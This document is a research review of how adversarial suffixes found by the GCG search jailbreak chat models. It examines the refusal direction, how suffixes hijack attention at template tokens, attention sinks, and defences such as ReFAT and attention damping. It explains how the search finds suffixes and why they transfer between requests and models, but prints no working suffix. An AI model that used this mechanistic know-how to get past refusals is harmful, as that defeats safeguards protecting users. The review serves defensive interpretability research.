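# Do Adversarial Suffixes Bypass a Language Model's Deliberation or Corrupt It?

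## What an adversarial suffix is, and how bypass would differ from corruption

An adversarial suffix is a short string of text, usually gibberish, that makes a language model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. A computer search finds the string, and the user pastes it after the request, which stays in plain language and keeps its meaning. Adversarial suffixes are one kind of jailbreak, which is any input that gets a model past its restrictions. Most handwritten jailbreaks are readable, and a reader can guess why a role-play or cover story might work. A suffix's success is harder to explain because the string usually has no readable meaning.

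An adversarial suffix could produce an unsafe answer in broadly two ways. It may bypass the processing that weighs the request against the model's rules, either by preventing that processing or by keeping its result from affecting the answer. Or it may corrupt the processing, which still runs but reaches the wrong result because the suffix has falsified something in it. The answer can look the same either way. It shows that a safeguard failed, as Ding, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncovering Why LLMs Fail*, but not which part of the internal process the attack changed. Researchers have to look inside the model to tell the two explanations apart.

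### Inside a chat model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, passes these lists through a stack of layers, and computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. It then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The intermediate numbers are called the model's activations.

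Each token position has its own running list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the step for one position as

*x*(new) = *x*(old) + *a* + *m*

where *a* is the output of the layer's attention and *m* the output of its MLP. Attention brings in information from other positions, with a weight for each. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on every position separately and transforms what is already there; Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, add that MLPs often retrieve stored facts. Only attention moves information between positions, and it runs one way. A position can draw on earlier positions and never on later ones.

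Under this one-way rule, the suffix cannot change the activations at the request's tokens, because it comes after them. It can only affect activations at its own positions and the ones that follow, either by changing what those later positions take up from the request or by adding material of its own.

Some of the tokens that follow come from the chat software, which wraps each message in fixed formatting, including a marker that ends the user's turn and another that opens the model's. These template tokens are identical in every conversation and are the last thing the model processes before it writes its first word. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* that the safety behaviour of many models relies heavily on information gathered at these positions. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports something similar for the tokens that open the model's turn.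 When the experimenters inserted those tokens again partway through a reply, the signal of harmfulness was much clearer there than in the surrounding text, in models from several developers.

Refusal comes from safety training. Developers usually fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning to favour the answers that people prefer, as *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) summarises. According to *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025), what the model has learned about safety shows mainly in the probabilities of the first few tokens of a reply. A reply that begins with an apology tends to continue as a refusal, while one that begins with agreement tends to continue as help. The search for suffixes exploits this tendency to keep helping after an agreeable start.

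### How the search finds a suffix

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, the method behind the best-studied suffixes. Its target is an agreeable opening, a phrase in which the model says yes and repeats the request back. In symbols, the search tries to make

−log *p*(agreeable opening | request + suffix)

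as small as possible, which is the same as making the opening as likely as possible.

The search starts from an arbitrary filler string and requires access to the model's internals. It computes a gradient, which estimates how small changes to the input would affect the probability of the opening. Tokens can only be swapped whole, so the search uses the gradient only to shortlist promising swaps. It then tests a sample of these on the model, keeps the best one and repeats the process from the improved string.

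This procedure doesn't reward grammar or sense, so the output is mostly gibberish. But Zou and colleagues noticed that one of their strings contained a phrase that amounts to an instruction to begin by agreeing, while others had no such structure. Text that means nothing to a person may still have a definite effect on a model, and some of it may even work as an ordinary but badly spelled instruction.

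Two features of the objective bear on whether a suffix bypasses deliberation or corrupts it. First, the target opening repeats the request. Zou and colleagues chose this because a search for a single agreeable word could produce a suffix that merely changes the subject, for example by telling the model to forget the question and tell a joke. A successful suffix must therefore leave the subject of the request available to the model, or the model could not answer it. Second, the objective does not refer to rules or harm, so a suffix that stops the model from weighing the request scores just as well as one that misleads it. The design of GCG cannot settle which of the two happens, and suffixes may not all work the same way.

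Researchers measure the result as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model gives the forbidden answer. For a single suffix, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, define it as the number of requests the suffix works on divided by the number they tried it on. Papers differ in what they count as a forbidden answer, so their percentages are only roughly comparable. Zou and colleagues counted any reasonable attempt to carry out the request, sometimes using human judgement. Ball and colleagues used a second language model as judge, and its verdicts matched human judgements in 98.65% of cases. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, used a classifier that grades answers from 0 to 1 and counted scores of 0.65 or higher as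 successes.

One suffix often works on many requests. Zou and colleagues optimised a single suffix on 25 harmful requests at once, then tested it on 100 new ones. It succeeded on 98% of the new requests with Vicuna-7B and 84% with Llama-2-7B-Chat, both small open models from 2023. Some of this is expected, because the search summed its score over all 25 requests, which favoured token swaps that helped with many of them.

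That explanation does not cover suffixes made for a single request, which also generalise. Ben-Tov and colleagues made 1,200 of these for Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, and tried them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on between 20% and 60%. Ball and colleagues found some suffixes that failed on the request they were made for but worked on others. In the four models they tested, similarity in meaning between two requests explained less than 5% of the variation in whether a suffix transferred. It is more likely that a suffix acts on something harmful requests have in common whatever their subject, such as the model's refusal mechanism. Ball and colleagues propose the refusal direction, a direction in the model's activations that tracks refusal and partly causes it.

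Suffixes also transfer between models, though less reliably. Zou and colleagues tried several suffixes developed on open models and counted a success if any one of them worked. They succeeded 86.6% of the time on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. They suspected that the GPT-3.5 rate was high because Vicuna, one of the open models, had been trained on ChatGPT's answers and was in some sense a copy of it. The developers have since replaced all three commercial models, so these results are weak evidence of how well a suffix from 2023 would work today.

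### Reading, cutting and copying

Three tools supply most of the evidence about what happens inside a model under attack.

The first is the probe, a simple classifier trained to detect one property from a model's activations. An experimenter runs harmful and harmless requests through the model, records the activations at some layer, trains the classifier to tell the two groups apart, and tests it on new requests. If it succeeds, the activations contain information that distinguishes the groups. This doesn't show that the model uses that information, because the model and the probe are trained in separate steps, as Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers*. Barez and colleagues add that a layer can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later part of the model uses. A probe's failure is also weak evidence that the information is absent, since it may be there in a form too complicated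 for a simple classifier to detect.

Harmfulness is especially hard to probe for reliably. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that were right more than 98% of the time on familiar kinds of data. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases, with no access to the model, did almost as well. On unfamiliar data, the accuracy of one probe on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell from 99.4% to 0.4%, because it classified nearly all of a standard set of harmful requests as harmless. The team also rewrote harmful requests to change only the dangerous content, for example by replacing a bomb with bread, and the probes still labeled most of them malicious.

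If a probe still registers harm during a successful suffix attack, the model may have recognised the harm, or the probe may be responding to the wording of the request, which the suffix leaves unchanged. A convincing result needs a probe that passes a test like Wang and colleagues', and preferably an intervention as well.

One such intervention is to cut the connection between two positions. Attention is the only route between positions, so an experimenter can set the attention weight between them to zero and observe how the output changes. Geva and colleagues introduced this method, called attention knockout, to study factual recall, with prompts such as one about who owns Beats Music (Apple). Blocking the last position's attention to the company named in the prompt, across the middle and upper layers, lowered the probability of the model's answer by up to 60%. A large effect like this proves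 that the connection mattered for that output, but not what it carried. A small effect is weaker evidence, since the information may already have crossed in an earlier layer. Geva and colleagues acknowledge this problem and tried to limit it by blocking several layers together.

The third tool, activation patching, copies activations from one run of the model into another. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), the model completes a sentence about where the Eiffel Tower is with "Paris", and the experimenter saves its activations. The model then processes the same sentence about the Colosseum, but the experimenter overwrites its activations at one layer and position with the saved ones. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, the saved activations were enough to cause the shift.

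*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that the direction of patching matters. Copying activations from a run that shows the behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether they are necessary to maintain it. The two tests can give different results. If a behaviour needs both component A and component B, breaking either one destroys it, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If either component is enough by itself, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but breaking A may have no effect because B takes over. Real models contain such backup components.

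A natural way to study a suffix is to copy activations from a successful attack into a failed attack on the same request. If the model then complies, those activations are sufficient for the jailbreak in that setting. The jailbreak may still start earlier in the network, because late activations already contain the results of earlier computation. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that patching results support claims only about the kind of prompts tested. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different patching techniques can lead to different conclusions, and gave tentative evidence that some put a model into states it would not normally enter.

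All three tools require access to a model's internals, which most researchers have only for open models. The open models in the suffix studies by Ball and Ben-Tov are small, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Any claim that the same mechanisms operate in the largest commercial systems is an extrapolation.

### What counts as deliberation

Deliberation here means the processing that weighs a request against the model's rules. The word describes a function and implies nothing about experience.

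A model that answers immediately has little room for deliberation. The processing has to happen in the layers, mostly before the first word of the reply, and may consist of only two steps: the activations register the request as harmful, and this raises the probability of a refusal. One could fairly call this a reflex rather than deliberation, but the question remains because registering harm and refusing are separate steps. An attack could interfere with the first, the second, or the link between them.

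Developers train a reasoning model to write out a chain of thought before it answers, which gives it a second place to deliberate. There the model can state a rule, apply it to the request and reach a conclusion, and every word becomes input for what it writes next. An attack could keep the model from stating the rule, introduce a false premise into the reasoning, or leave the reasoning intact but stop the answer from following its conclusion.

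Ding and colleagues caution against treating a model's written reasoning as a transcript of the processing underneath. They point to experiments in which a biased prompt changed a model's answer but the bias never appeared in the written reasoning, and to others in which the final answer did not depend on the steps that supposedly led to it. The chain of thought is good evidence about behaviour, but it needs support from the tools above to serve as evidence about mechanism.

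### Two forms of bypass, and corruption

A suffix could bypass deliberation in two ways. The model might not deliberate at all, or it might reach a sound verdict that doesn't determine its answer. In corruption, the model deliberates and its verdict does determine the answer, but the suffix has falsified the inputs or steps of that deliberation. Bypass is like a visitor getting through a gate because the guard is away, or because the gate opens even though the guard said no. If the guard lets the visitor in after checking a forged pass, that is like corruption.

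Bypass and corruption are sometimes hard to tell apart. Suppose a suffix keeps the signs of harm in a request from reaching the template tokens. This could count as bypass, because the model had nothing to deliberate about, or as corruption, because it deliberated on altered input. The activations at the template tokens can help distinguish the two. If they resemble those for a harmless request, and the model treats the request as harmless, corruption is the better description. If they show no assessment of harm either way, bypass is the better description. Some measurements will fall between these cases.

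| Test | Bypass: no deliberation | Bypass: verdict does not govern | Corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do signs of recognised harm survive a successful attack? | Not where the weighing would take place | Yes, about as strong as in a refusal | Weak or reversed if the inputs are false; they may survive if a later step is false |
| Does blocking one pathway restore refusal? | Yes, if the request can then reach the weighing | Yes, even with a cut made after the verdict has formed | Only with a cut made before the verdict forms |
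| What does the written reasoning say? | Nothing about the rules | It concludes that the model should refuse, and the answer complies | It discusses the rules and wrongly concludes that the request is allowed |
| Does longer reasoning help? | Yes, if the extra text gets the weighing started | Hardly, since the verdict is already right | It may expose the error or build on it |

In the second test, cutting every connection from the suffix to the rest of the text amounts to deleting the suffix, so refusal should return under all three descriptions. Only a narrower cut can help distinguish them, and what it shows depends on where it is made. In the first test, signs of harm at the request's own tokens survive any suffix, because those tokens come before the suffix and cannot attend to it. The test therefore has to look for signs of harm at later positions.

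The possibilities differ most clearly in a reasoning model's chain of thought. If it ends in refusal but the answer complies, this fits the second form of bypass and neither of the alternatives, provided the text reflects the processing that produced the answer.

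## Suffixes that push a model away from its refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed a single refusal direction in the activations of each of 13 open chat models. They could stop a model from refusing harmful requests by erasing this direction, and make it refuse even harmless ones by adding it. They also found that adversarial suffixes suppress the refusal direction, and several later studies of suffixes build on that result.

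### How researchers compute the direction

The method needs one set of harmful requests and one set of harmless requests. An experimenter runs both through the model and records the activations at one layer, at the last token before the reply. The direction is the difference between the two averages:

*r* = average(harmful) − average(harmless)

Other layers and nearby token positions give slightly different candidate directions. The experimenter keeps the one that best controls refusal, so that adding it makes the model refuse and erasing it stops the model from refusing.

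Erasing the refusal direction means subtracting the part of an activation that lies along it. If *r̂* is the direction scaled to length 1, an activation *a* becomes *a* − (*a*·*r̂*)*r̂*, where the dot product *a*·*r̂* measures how far *a* extends along *r̂*. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but the calculation works the same way in two. If the refusal direction is (1, 0) and a harmful request produces the activation (4, 1), then *a*·*r̂* is 4 and erasing the direction leaves (0, 1).

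Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, repeated the erasure on four models with 200 harmful requests, and the share of harmful answers rose steeply in all four. There is little doubt that the direction helps cause refusal in models like these, but it is less clear what the direction represents. The two sets of requests differ both in whether they are harmful and in whether the model is about to refuse them, and the subtraction mixes these differences. Ball and colleagues describe the direction as capturing the model's internal representation of harmfulness, while its usual name suggests a decision to refuse.

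Whether these suffixes bypass deliberation or corrupt it depends heavily on what the refusal direction encodes. If it encodes "this is harmful", a suffix that reduces activation along it corrupts deliberation by falsifying something the model uses to decide. If it encodes only "I will refuse", a suffix could bypass deliberation by reducing that activation while leaving the model's recognition of harm intact.

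### Which suffixes work on new requests

Ball and colleagues measured how well movement along the refusal direction predicts a suffix's success in Qwen-2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-1B, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. For each of 100 harmful requests, they ran the GCG search 100 times from different random seeds, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tried every suffix on the 99 requests it was not made for, a total of 990,000 request-suffix pairs per model.

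They described each combination with three quantities. The activation at the end of the user's message is *a* when the request stands alone and *a*′ when the suffix follows it.

- Refusal connectivity is *a*·*r*, the extent to which the request alone activates the refusal direction.
- Suffix push is *a*·*r* − *a*′·*r*, the amount by which the suffix lowers that value.
- Orthogonal shift is the length of (*a*′ − *p*(*a*′)) − (*a* − *p*(*a*)), where *p* gives the part of an activation that lies along *r*. It measures how far the suffix moves the activation in all other directions together.

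Suppose a suffix moves the request in the example from (4, 1) to (1, 3). The request's refusal connectivity was 4 and its value along the refusal direction is now 1, so the push is 3. The other coordinate rose from 1 to 3, so the orthogonal shift is 2.

The team used logistic regression, a model for yes-or-no outcomes, to predict which combinations of request and suffix would produce a forbidden answer. They controlled for differences in how easy the requests were to jailbreak and how strong the suffixes were. They also standardized each quantity, so its coefficient gives the effect of an increase of one standard deviation. A positive coefficient means that the increase makes success more likely.

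| Model | Suffix push | Refusal connectivity | Orthogonal shift | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 3.05 | −1.29 | 0.29 | 69% |
| Vicuna-13B | 3.45 | −4.85 | −0.78 | 50% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 3.61 | −1.38 | −0.28 | 59% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.06 | −0.18 (not significant) | 0.53 | 19% |

Push is the strongest predictor in every model except Vicuna. For Qwen, one extra standard deviation of push multiplies the odds of success by about 21 when the other two quantities are at their averages. For Llama-3.2 the factor is about 3, and most of the variation in that model remains unexplained. Higher refusal connectivity makes a request harder to jailbreak in three of the four models. The effect is largest in Vicuna, whose requests varied most in connectivity and which answered some of them without a suffix. The signs of these effects suggest that success depends on the value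 left along the refusal direction after the push, so a request that starts with a higher value needs a bigger push.

The orthogonal shift is harder to interpret. By itself it predicted success in all four models, but once the regression included push, its effect was small, and positive in some models and negative in others. Strong suffixes probably move activations a long way in general, with the movement along the refusal direction accounting for most of their success.

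Similarity of meaning explained less than 5% of the variation on its own, and adding it to these three raised the explained variation only from 68.8% to 69.3% in Qwen and from 59.2% to 60.8% in Llama-2. Its small predictive value depended on how Ball and colleagues measured it. In Qwen, similarity between the model's own activations had a coefficient of 0.65, compared with 0.23 for similarity measured by a separate language model built to compare sentences. Requests that the model processes alike share suffixes slightly more often than requests that merely have similar meanings.

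Push also predicted whether suffixes made on Llama-3.2 would succeed on Qwen. Suffixes made on Qwen had too few successes on Llama-3.2 for the team to find any pattern.

These correlations could arise simply because a successful attack ends in compliance. Anything that tracks the model's decision to refuse will be low whenever an attack succeeds, whatever caused that decision. The drop also isn't specific to suffixes. Coalson and Hong compared six kinds of jailbreak, including GCG and several readable ones, and all of them reduced the activations' alignment with the refusal direction, by up to 83%. An experimenter has to undo the drop to find out whether it helps the attack succeed.

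### Putting the direction back

Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, measured how attacks change activations in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. They applied four attacks to 400 harmful requests, kept the cases where the attack succeeded, and averaged the change each attack made. In all but the earliest layers, the change pointed away from the refusal direction far more than chance would predict. In a two-dimensional plot of activations from one middle layer of Llama-3, the attacked requests moved from the region of harmful requests towards that of harmless ones. Yu and colleagues concluded that attacks make malicious requests look more benign to the model, which in this report's terms is a claim of corruption.

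They then reran the successful attacks, but at each layer they reset the activation's value along the refusal direction to its average for harmful requests without an attack, and left the rest of the activation unchanged. In the two-dimensional example, if that average is 4, the attacked activation (1, 3) becomes (4, 3). This removes the push along the refusal direction and keeps the orthogonal shift of 2. Attack success fell sharply for all four attacks on all three models, and the quality of the models' writing did not suffer.

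Together with the erasure experiments, this is good evidence that the drop along the refusal direction helps cause compliance. Erasing the direction is enough to make the model comply, and the attacks fail without the drop. Explaining the drop as only a by-product is therefore at least incomplete.

But the experiment doesn't support the stronger claim that the request looked benign to the model. Adding the refusal direction makes a model refuse even a harmless request, so resetting it to a high value should restore refusal whether the suffix hid the harm from the model or blocked the refusal after the model had registered the harm. Yu and colleagues didn't restrict the repair to late layers, after a verdict might have formed, which could have helped to separate these two explanations.

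### Training a model to refuse without it

Yu and colleagues also used the finding to build a defence called ReFAT. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless ones paired with helpful answers, plus 150 harmless requests that sound risky. On some of the training passes over harmful requests, they removed the refusal direction from the activations, so the model had to learn to refuse without its most obvious cue. The direction moves as the model changes, so they recomputed it every four training steps. They remove the direction only during training, not when the finished model is in use.

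They trained a second version of each model on the same refusals but left the direction in place, to separate the effect of removing the direction from the effect of extra training. The table gives attack success rates for GCG suffixes and for directly erasing the direction, averaged over three automated judges.

| Model and attack | No extra training | Refusal training only | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
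| Llama-3-8B, GCG | 27.1% | 28.3% | 13.3% |
| Mistral-7B, GCG | 63.5% | 57.5% | 16.6% |
| Gemma-7B, GCG | 61.4% | 54.7% | 11.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, erasure | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral-7B, erasure | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma-7B, erasure | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

More refusal examples alone barely helped against suffixes, while removing the refusal direction during training cut the suffixes' success rate by between half and four fifths. Scores on a general knowledge test stayed within a point of the originals. Yu and colleagues calculate that the method needs about 1,700 times less computation than a rival defence that runs the GCG search during training. However, two other methods did better against suffixes on Llama-3-8B, reducing the suffixes' success rate to 11.8% and 9.1%.

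Some suffixes still worked. Yu and colleagues noticed that these often made the model switch to another language or to slang, unlike the plain English requests they had used to compute the direction. A single direction measured on one kind of text evidently doesn't capture every way a model can be made to comply.

The exact figures deserve some caution, because Coalson and Hong could not reliably reproduce ReFAT's results and found no official code. There is better evidence for the general idea. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a similar method, DeepRefusal, in *Beyond Surface Alignment*. It erases the refusal direction at random layers and token positions during training and also teaches the model to recover after a harmful opening. They report that it cuts attack success by about 95% across six attacks. When Coalson and Hong tested DeepRefusal on five models, GCG succeeded 1.5%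 to 11% of the time, compared with 17.5% to 59.5% on the same models without it.

In their own method, Coalson and Hong find a refusal direction, erase it, and train the model to refuse without it. They then find the new direction, erase both, and train again, continuing for ten rounds. GCG succeeded at most 3% of the time against the resulting models, even though the search ran directly against each one. In their Llama-3-8B, erasing all ten directions raised the rate of harmful answers only from 0% to 1%. A suffix reduced activation along the five most active directions by only 10 to 15%.

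Models trained with these defences learned to refuse harmful requests with the refusal direction removed, and they still answered most harmless ones. Some information that separates the two must therefore exist elsewhere in the activations. This counts against the idea that the refusal direction is the model's whole representation of harm. The result doesn't show that the original models used the other information, since retraining may have taught them to.

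### Harm, or only refusal?

A model can decline a request for reasons unrelated to harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for eleven categories of refusal, some about safety and others about missing information or missing abilities. The directions were clearly different, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical. Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse harmful and harmless requests alike. Even the direction computed from incomplete questions, which carries no obvious signal of danger, had this effect.

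When Joad and colleagues erased the safety direction, refusals on safety grounds fell sharply, but the models still refused roughly 30 to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. The safety direction therefore has some content specific to safety and is not just a general signal to refuse. That content could be a trace of harm or the particular way models word a safety refusal.

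Some evidence suggests that the refusal direction partly reflects how refusals are worded. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to begin their refusals in either 8 or 16 different ways. Erasing the refusal direction lowered the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points with 8 openings and by at most 37.5 with 16. If the direction represented only harm, the number of openings shouldn't matter much.

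Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, devised a more direct test. They extracted one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal, and the two were nearly unrelated, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama-2. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" for yes or "No" for no. The model therefore has to use an agreeable word to label a request harmful, which sets harmfulness and refusal against each other.

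Asked whether a request about baking a cake was harmful, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". The unchanged answer could just mean that the refusal direction had no effect, but it did have one in an example about making a bomb from Zhao and colleagues' conference slides. There the model answered "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction changed this to "No". If the direction represented harmfulness, adding it should have made "Certainly" more likely. Instead, it seems to make words that sound like a refusal more likely, even where they amount to calling a bomb request harmless.

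This is the best evidence that a push along the refusal direction need not change how the model represents harm. However, the two teams took their measurements at different tokens. Zhao and colleagues extracted their refusal direction at the end of the prompt, after the template tokens, and their harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's instruction. Yu and colleagues used the last token of the user's turn, so their refusal feature may contain more of the harm signal than Zhao and colleagues' refusal direction does. Both teams could be right about the directions they measured.

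If harm and refusal are close to perpendicular, a suffix that weakened the harm signal would barely change the push that Ball and colleagues measured. The weakening would show up in their orthogonal shift, mixed in with every other change. The shift measures only how far an activation moved, not in which direction, so its small and inconsistent effect can't rule out a loss of the harm signal.

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, looked at many more directions, computing them for 1,036 pairs. They did this by having language models write pairs of short stories that contrast a concept with its opposite. They then added a GCG-style suffix and checked which directions the model's activations moved along most at the last token before the reply. The largest movements were towards concepts such as generating harmful content and disclosing secrets. In Qwen3-8B,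 fulfilling a request written in cipher was among the top three.

The cipher result hints at corruption, since the model may be treating gibberish as a coded instruction. But movement towards "generating harmful content" looks more like a model preparing to comply than one to which the request has come to seem benign. When Scherbakov and colleagues steered the activations back, the average harmfulness score of the answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.527 to 0.079 in Qwen3-8B and from 0.340 to 0.201 in Llama-3.1-8B. Steering along random directions also lowered Qwen's score, to 0.377, so part of that drop came simply from disturbing the model. They also warn that a strong reading for one concept may come from a neighbouring one.

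On balance, the refusal direction seems to encode something closer to "I will refuse" than to "this is harmful", at least when researchers measure it just before the reply. A suffix could therefore reduce activation along this direction without changing the model's assessment of harm, which would be bypass. But a suffix that corrupted that assessment at an earlier stage would also reduce the activation, because a model that assesses a request as harmless has no basis for refusing it. To tell these cases apart, researchers need a measure of the model's harm assessment that doesn't depend on refusal, and an explanation of how the suffix reduces the activation. Ben-Tov and colleagues traced one such mechanism, in which strong suffixes dominate the template tokens' attention and the request receives less of it.

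## Suffixes that dominate the last tokens before the answer

A suffix can lower a model's activation along the refusal direction only through attention, which is the only way information moves between positions. The template tokens after the suffix are always the same, so any information they contain about a particular request comes from earlier positions.

Leong and colleagues tested how much refusal depends on this borrowed information in six chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same length in tokens, so that every position had a counterpart, and copied activations from the harmless run into the harmful one. Copying them at the template tokens made compliance more likely than copying them at the request's own tokens. When a request was harmful, many attention heads (the parallel units that make up each attention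 layer) also gave less weight to the request and more to the template at the last position.

These models seem to condense the request into a kind of summary at the template tokens, and their refusals seem to depend on it. An attack that disrupts this summary would then not need to disguise the request. Consistent with this, Leong and colleagues made the models comply with harmful requests by changing activations only at the template tokens.

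### Cutting the suffix off from the template

Ben-Tov and colleagues asked whether GCG suffixes work this way. They analyzed successful attacks on Gemma2-2B and checked their findings on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, two other open model families.

When attention knockout stopped the template tokens from attending to the suffix, the model went back to refusing almost every time. The template tokens could still attend to the request, and the reply could still attend to the suffix directly.

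The suffix's effect on the template tokens must do more than produce the agreeable opening that GCG searches for, probably because each later word of the reply also draws on those tokens. When the team started the reply with agreement themselves and made the same cut between the suffix and the template tokens, the model still refused in most cases. The direct route from the suffix to the reply, which the cut left open, was usually too weak to sustain the attack.

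Knockout shows that the connection is necessary. To test whether the activations it produces are sufficient, Ben-Tov and colleagues took 300 pairs of attacks, one successful and one failed, and copied activations at the template tokens from the successful attack into the failed one. This could make the failed attack succeed. Together, the two experiments place the critical step in the few tokens just before the reply.

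These results don't show whether the suffix bypasses or corrupts deliberation at that step, because a cut made before any verdict could form should restore refusal in both cases. The cut may also have worked partly by restoring attention the request had lost, since the attention weights at a position add up to 1 and the usual form of knockout increases the remaining weights to keep that total.

### How much of the template's information comes from the suffix

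Ben-Tov and colleagues needed to measure how much a suffix dominates the template tokens. Attention weights alone are not enough, because attention multiplies each weight by a vector from the earlier position. A position with a large weight can still contribute little if its vector is short.

The dominance score uses the finished contributions. At a given layer, the attention output at a template token is a sum,

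*o* = *o*(request) + *o*(suffix) + *o*(everything else)

and the dominance of the suffix is

*D*(suffix) = (*o*(suffix) · *o*) / (*o* · *o*)

Dominance measures how much of the total output the suffix supplies, counting only movement in the direction of that total. Suppose the suffix contributes (4, 1), the request contributes (0, 1) and nothing else contributes. The total is (4, 2), and its dot product with itself is 20. The suffix's dot product with the total is 4×4 + 1×2 = 18, so its dominance is 18/20 = 0.9. The request's is 0×4 + 1×2 = 2, which gives 2/20 = 0.1. The shares always add up to 1, but a contribution that points against the total has a negative share, so the others add up to more than 1.

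GCG suffixes had about 1.5 times the dominance of other text in the same position. The request's contribution to the template tokens faded correspondingly early, from about layer 7 of 26 in Gemma2-2B. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this hijacking because the suffix takes over the process by which the template tokens normally gather context.

Dominance also helps explain why one suffix can work on many unrelated requests. A suffix's dominance correlated with the share of requests it worked on, at 0.55 in Gemma2-2B and 0.62 in Qwen2.5. If the information in the template tokens comes mostly from the suffix, the user's request should make little difference. This fits Ball and colleagues' finding that how similar two requests are in meaning barely predicts whether a suffix transfers from one to the other.

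A correlation of 0.55 leaves more than half of the variation between suffixes unexplained. This may be partly because dominance measures the size of a suffix's contribution, regardless of its effect. Two suffixes can dominate the template tokens equally even if one lowers the activation along the refusal direction far more than the other.

The request may also fade less than it appears to. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so information that the template tokens took from the request in the first few layers may still be there in later ones. A low share is also not zero, and detecting that a request is dangerous could take much less information than working out what it asks for.

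### Damping the strongest contributions

If suffixes depend on an abnormal concentration of influence, weakening that concentration should stop them. Ben-Tov and colleagues tried this as a defence, scaling down only the strongest 1% of the contributions to the template tokens. The defence needs no retraining.

Attack success fell from 60% to 9%, 16% and 24% on the three models, with a small loss in usefulness on ordinary tasks. The team chose the test cases so that 60% of attacks would succeed without the defence, so the relative reductions of 85%, 73% and 60% are more informative than the absolute rates.

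Damping is a narrower intervention than knockout, since most of what the suffix contributes still gets through. It works so well because the attack relies on a few very strong contributions, and its small effect on ordinary prompts suggests that they rarely do. The defense may not hold up, because an attacker who knew about it could run a new search against the defended model and might find suffixes that spread their influence more evenly.

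### Suffix tokens as attention sinks

A suffix can gain this much influence by exploiting attention sinks, which are tokens that receive far more attention from later positions than their meaning would justify. The most familiar sink is the token that marks the beginning of the text, but punctuation and template tokens are often sinks too. A common explanation is that a head's attention weights must add up to 1 even when no token is relevant to it, so the head learns to put the surplus on a token where it has little effect.

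Sinks are a normal part of how language models work. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes them as crucial for fluent text, but also connects them to a known failure in which a model asked to repeat one word many times drifts into unrelated text. Sinks can also occur after the start of the text. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues) identifies a different kind of sink at these later tokens. A string of gibberish could therefore, in principle, contain sinks.

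*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, reports that the tokens in adversarial suffixes are prone to becoming sinks. In its experiments, strengthening those sinks' influence on the model raised attack success by up to 276%, and weakening it cut success by up to 84%. These changes are relative, so a 276% rise would take a success rate of 20% to about 75%, and an 84% cut would take a rate of 50% to 8%.

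In the same experiments, sink tokens caused small changes along the refusal direction, which added up from layer to layer until the activation pointed much less towards refusal. The dominance score measures the size of a suffix's contribution but not this effect on refusal. An ordinary sink can draw a great deal of attention and still be harmless because it passes on almost nothing, but the sinks in a successful suffix pass on information that moves the activation away from refusal.

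Attention only moves this material, so something else must produce it. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors*, also from ICML 2026, studied four small safety classifiers and traced the material to MLP neurons in the early layers at the suffix positions. Attention then spread it to the rest of the text.

### Why so much depends on so few tokens

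Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) showed in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes how a reply begins, which they called shallow safety alignment. A model whose refusals depended on its whole reply would be harder to defeat at the template tokens.

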